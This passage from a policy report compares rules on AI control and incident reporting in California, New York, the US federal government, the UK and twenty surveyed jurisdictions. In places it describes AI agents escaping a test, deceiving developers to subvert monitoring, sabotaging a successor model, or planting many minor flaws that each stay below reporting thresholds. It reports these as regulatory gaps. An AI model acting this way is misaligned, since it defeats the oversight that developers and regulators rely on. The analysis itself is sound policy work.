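| California: SB 53 | Yes, among reportable incidents | Yes | No set test, but large developers must publish and follow their approach | State emergency office receives reports; attorney general enforces |
| New York: RAISE Act | Broadly follows California | Broadly follows California | Broadly follows California | Office in the financial regulator; attorney general |
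| US: White House accord | Depends on standards still to come | Depends on standards still to come | Outside audits, whose scope is not yet clear | Auditors that the companies hire |
| UK | In policy statements, but no dedicated law | No dedicated law | No; the AI Security Institute tests by agreement | AI Security Institute, without power to order changes |
| Twenty jurisdictions in the August 2026 survey | Varies | Few binding duties on developers | Binding evaluation duty on developers only in the EU | Mostly existing regulators |

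Of these, only the EU's rules directly require a developer to reduce the risk of losing control of its model, though the company chooses most of the measures. California and New York mainly require disclosure, while the White House accord and British testing are voluntary.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. This requirement refers more clearly to the problem of AI control than anything in the AI Act itself.

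The company decides what to promise in its framework, though. If it promises to monitor every session of its internal coding agent, the law requires it to do so, but a promise to "consider appropriate oversight" leaves little to enforce. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with 3% of a large company's turnover. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. For agents that are never released to customers, this schedule is firmer than what the EU requires.

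SB 53 has weaker rules on incidents. It includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025), but only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. They have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

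The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, as far as is known, and an agent can escape a test without deceiving anyone. California law therefore probably did not require OpenAI to disclose the breach. Bastians and Herbosch draw the same contrast between the EU and the American states, but warn that the EU's advantage may be partly luck.

Gomez and colleagues compared SB 53 with the EU's rules and, according to a summary by Schwab and colleagues, found gaps in incident reporting that matter for control. There is no way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report, so a coding agent could plant fifty minor flaws and each could stay below the threshold. There is also no duty to report near misses and no faster procedure for harm that would be irreversible.

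New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul's December 2025 announcement described a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its reporting deadline is shorter than the five days the Code allows for a cybersecurity breach but longer than the two days it allows for critical infrastructure, so Foxxelabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* is only partly right to call the rule more demanding than Europe's.

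Other states may go further. Huxiu describes an Illinois AI safety measure that applies to development as well as deployment. It also says that US state rules regulate training mainly indirectly, through assessments of internal use and annual third-party audits. An annual audit could reveal that a company never installed the monitor it described, but it would be too infrequent to keep up with an agent whose permissions change every week.

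### Voluntary commitments in Washington and London

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, so the accord is not limited to systems that exceed human ability. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

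"Internal controls" usually means a company's own procedures for managing risk, such as who signs off on a decision. The standards could include limits on what an agent can access and independent tests of its monitor, or cover only organisation charts and paperwork. The auditors will start before the standards exist, so they may at first measure each company against its own policies. Because each company hires its auditor, the accord needs rules on independence at least as strict as those in the Code.

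Even so, the accord includes Meta, which declined to sign the Code. If the auditors are allowed to inspect internal agents and publish their findings, outsiders will learn more about control at the participating companies than any American state law requires those companies to disclose.

The UK has made human control a central aim of its AI policy but has not put it into a dedicated law. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before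 a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

For now, Britain's main contribution is the AI Security Institute, whose research on monitoring is among the best any government has published. The institute depends on companies' cooperation for access to their models, and it can't order a company to fix what it finds. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has extensive legal powers but little public record of testing so far.

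### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty "middle powers", which they define as jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but influence how people use AI. The EU is one of the twenty. They looked for provisions in four areas: assessment of systemic risk, evaluation, prohibitions, and reporting of serious incidents. They also recorded when a jurisdiction had none.

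Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions in the survey have provisions in at least three of the areas, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions imposes a binding duty on a model's developer to evaluate it. Most existing duties apply to businesses that use or sell AI systems, and regulators already supervised these businesses for other reasons.

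The survey therefore contains few examples of mandatory AI control. A hospital regulator can require a hospital to supervise an AI assistant, but it can't make the developer test whether a coding agent sabotages its next model. Nearly four times as many prohibitions concern what people do with a system as what the system can do. Almost every evaluation body in the survey lacks the power to act on its findings. The figures date from 30 July 2026, and some countries are preparing stricter rules, including Kenya and Nigeria, whose draft duties for providers are among the most demanding in the sample.

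These countries may still benefit from European rules if companies apply them everywhere. Schwab and colleagues explain that researchers disagree about how likely this is. Some argue that a company can sell the same model worldwide and write the detailed documentation only for Europe, because most of the cost is in building the model. Others argue that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that changing a model for each market would be expensive.

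The effect of EU rules outside Europe probably differs by AI control measure. A company that secures its model weights for European regulators has to protect them everywhere, because a theft from any of its data centres would defeat the purpose. Monitoring the agent that writes its training software also benefits customers everywhere, since they all receive the resulting model. Reports to regulators are much easier to limit to Europe, so a government elsewhere could benefit from the safeguards without receiving the test results that would show whether they work.
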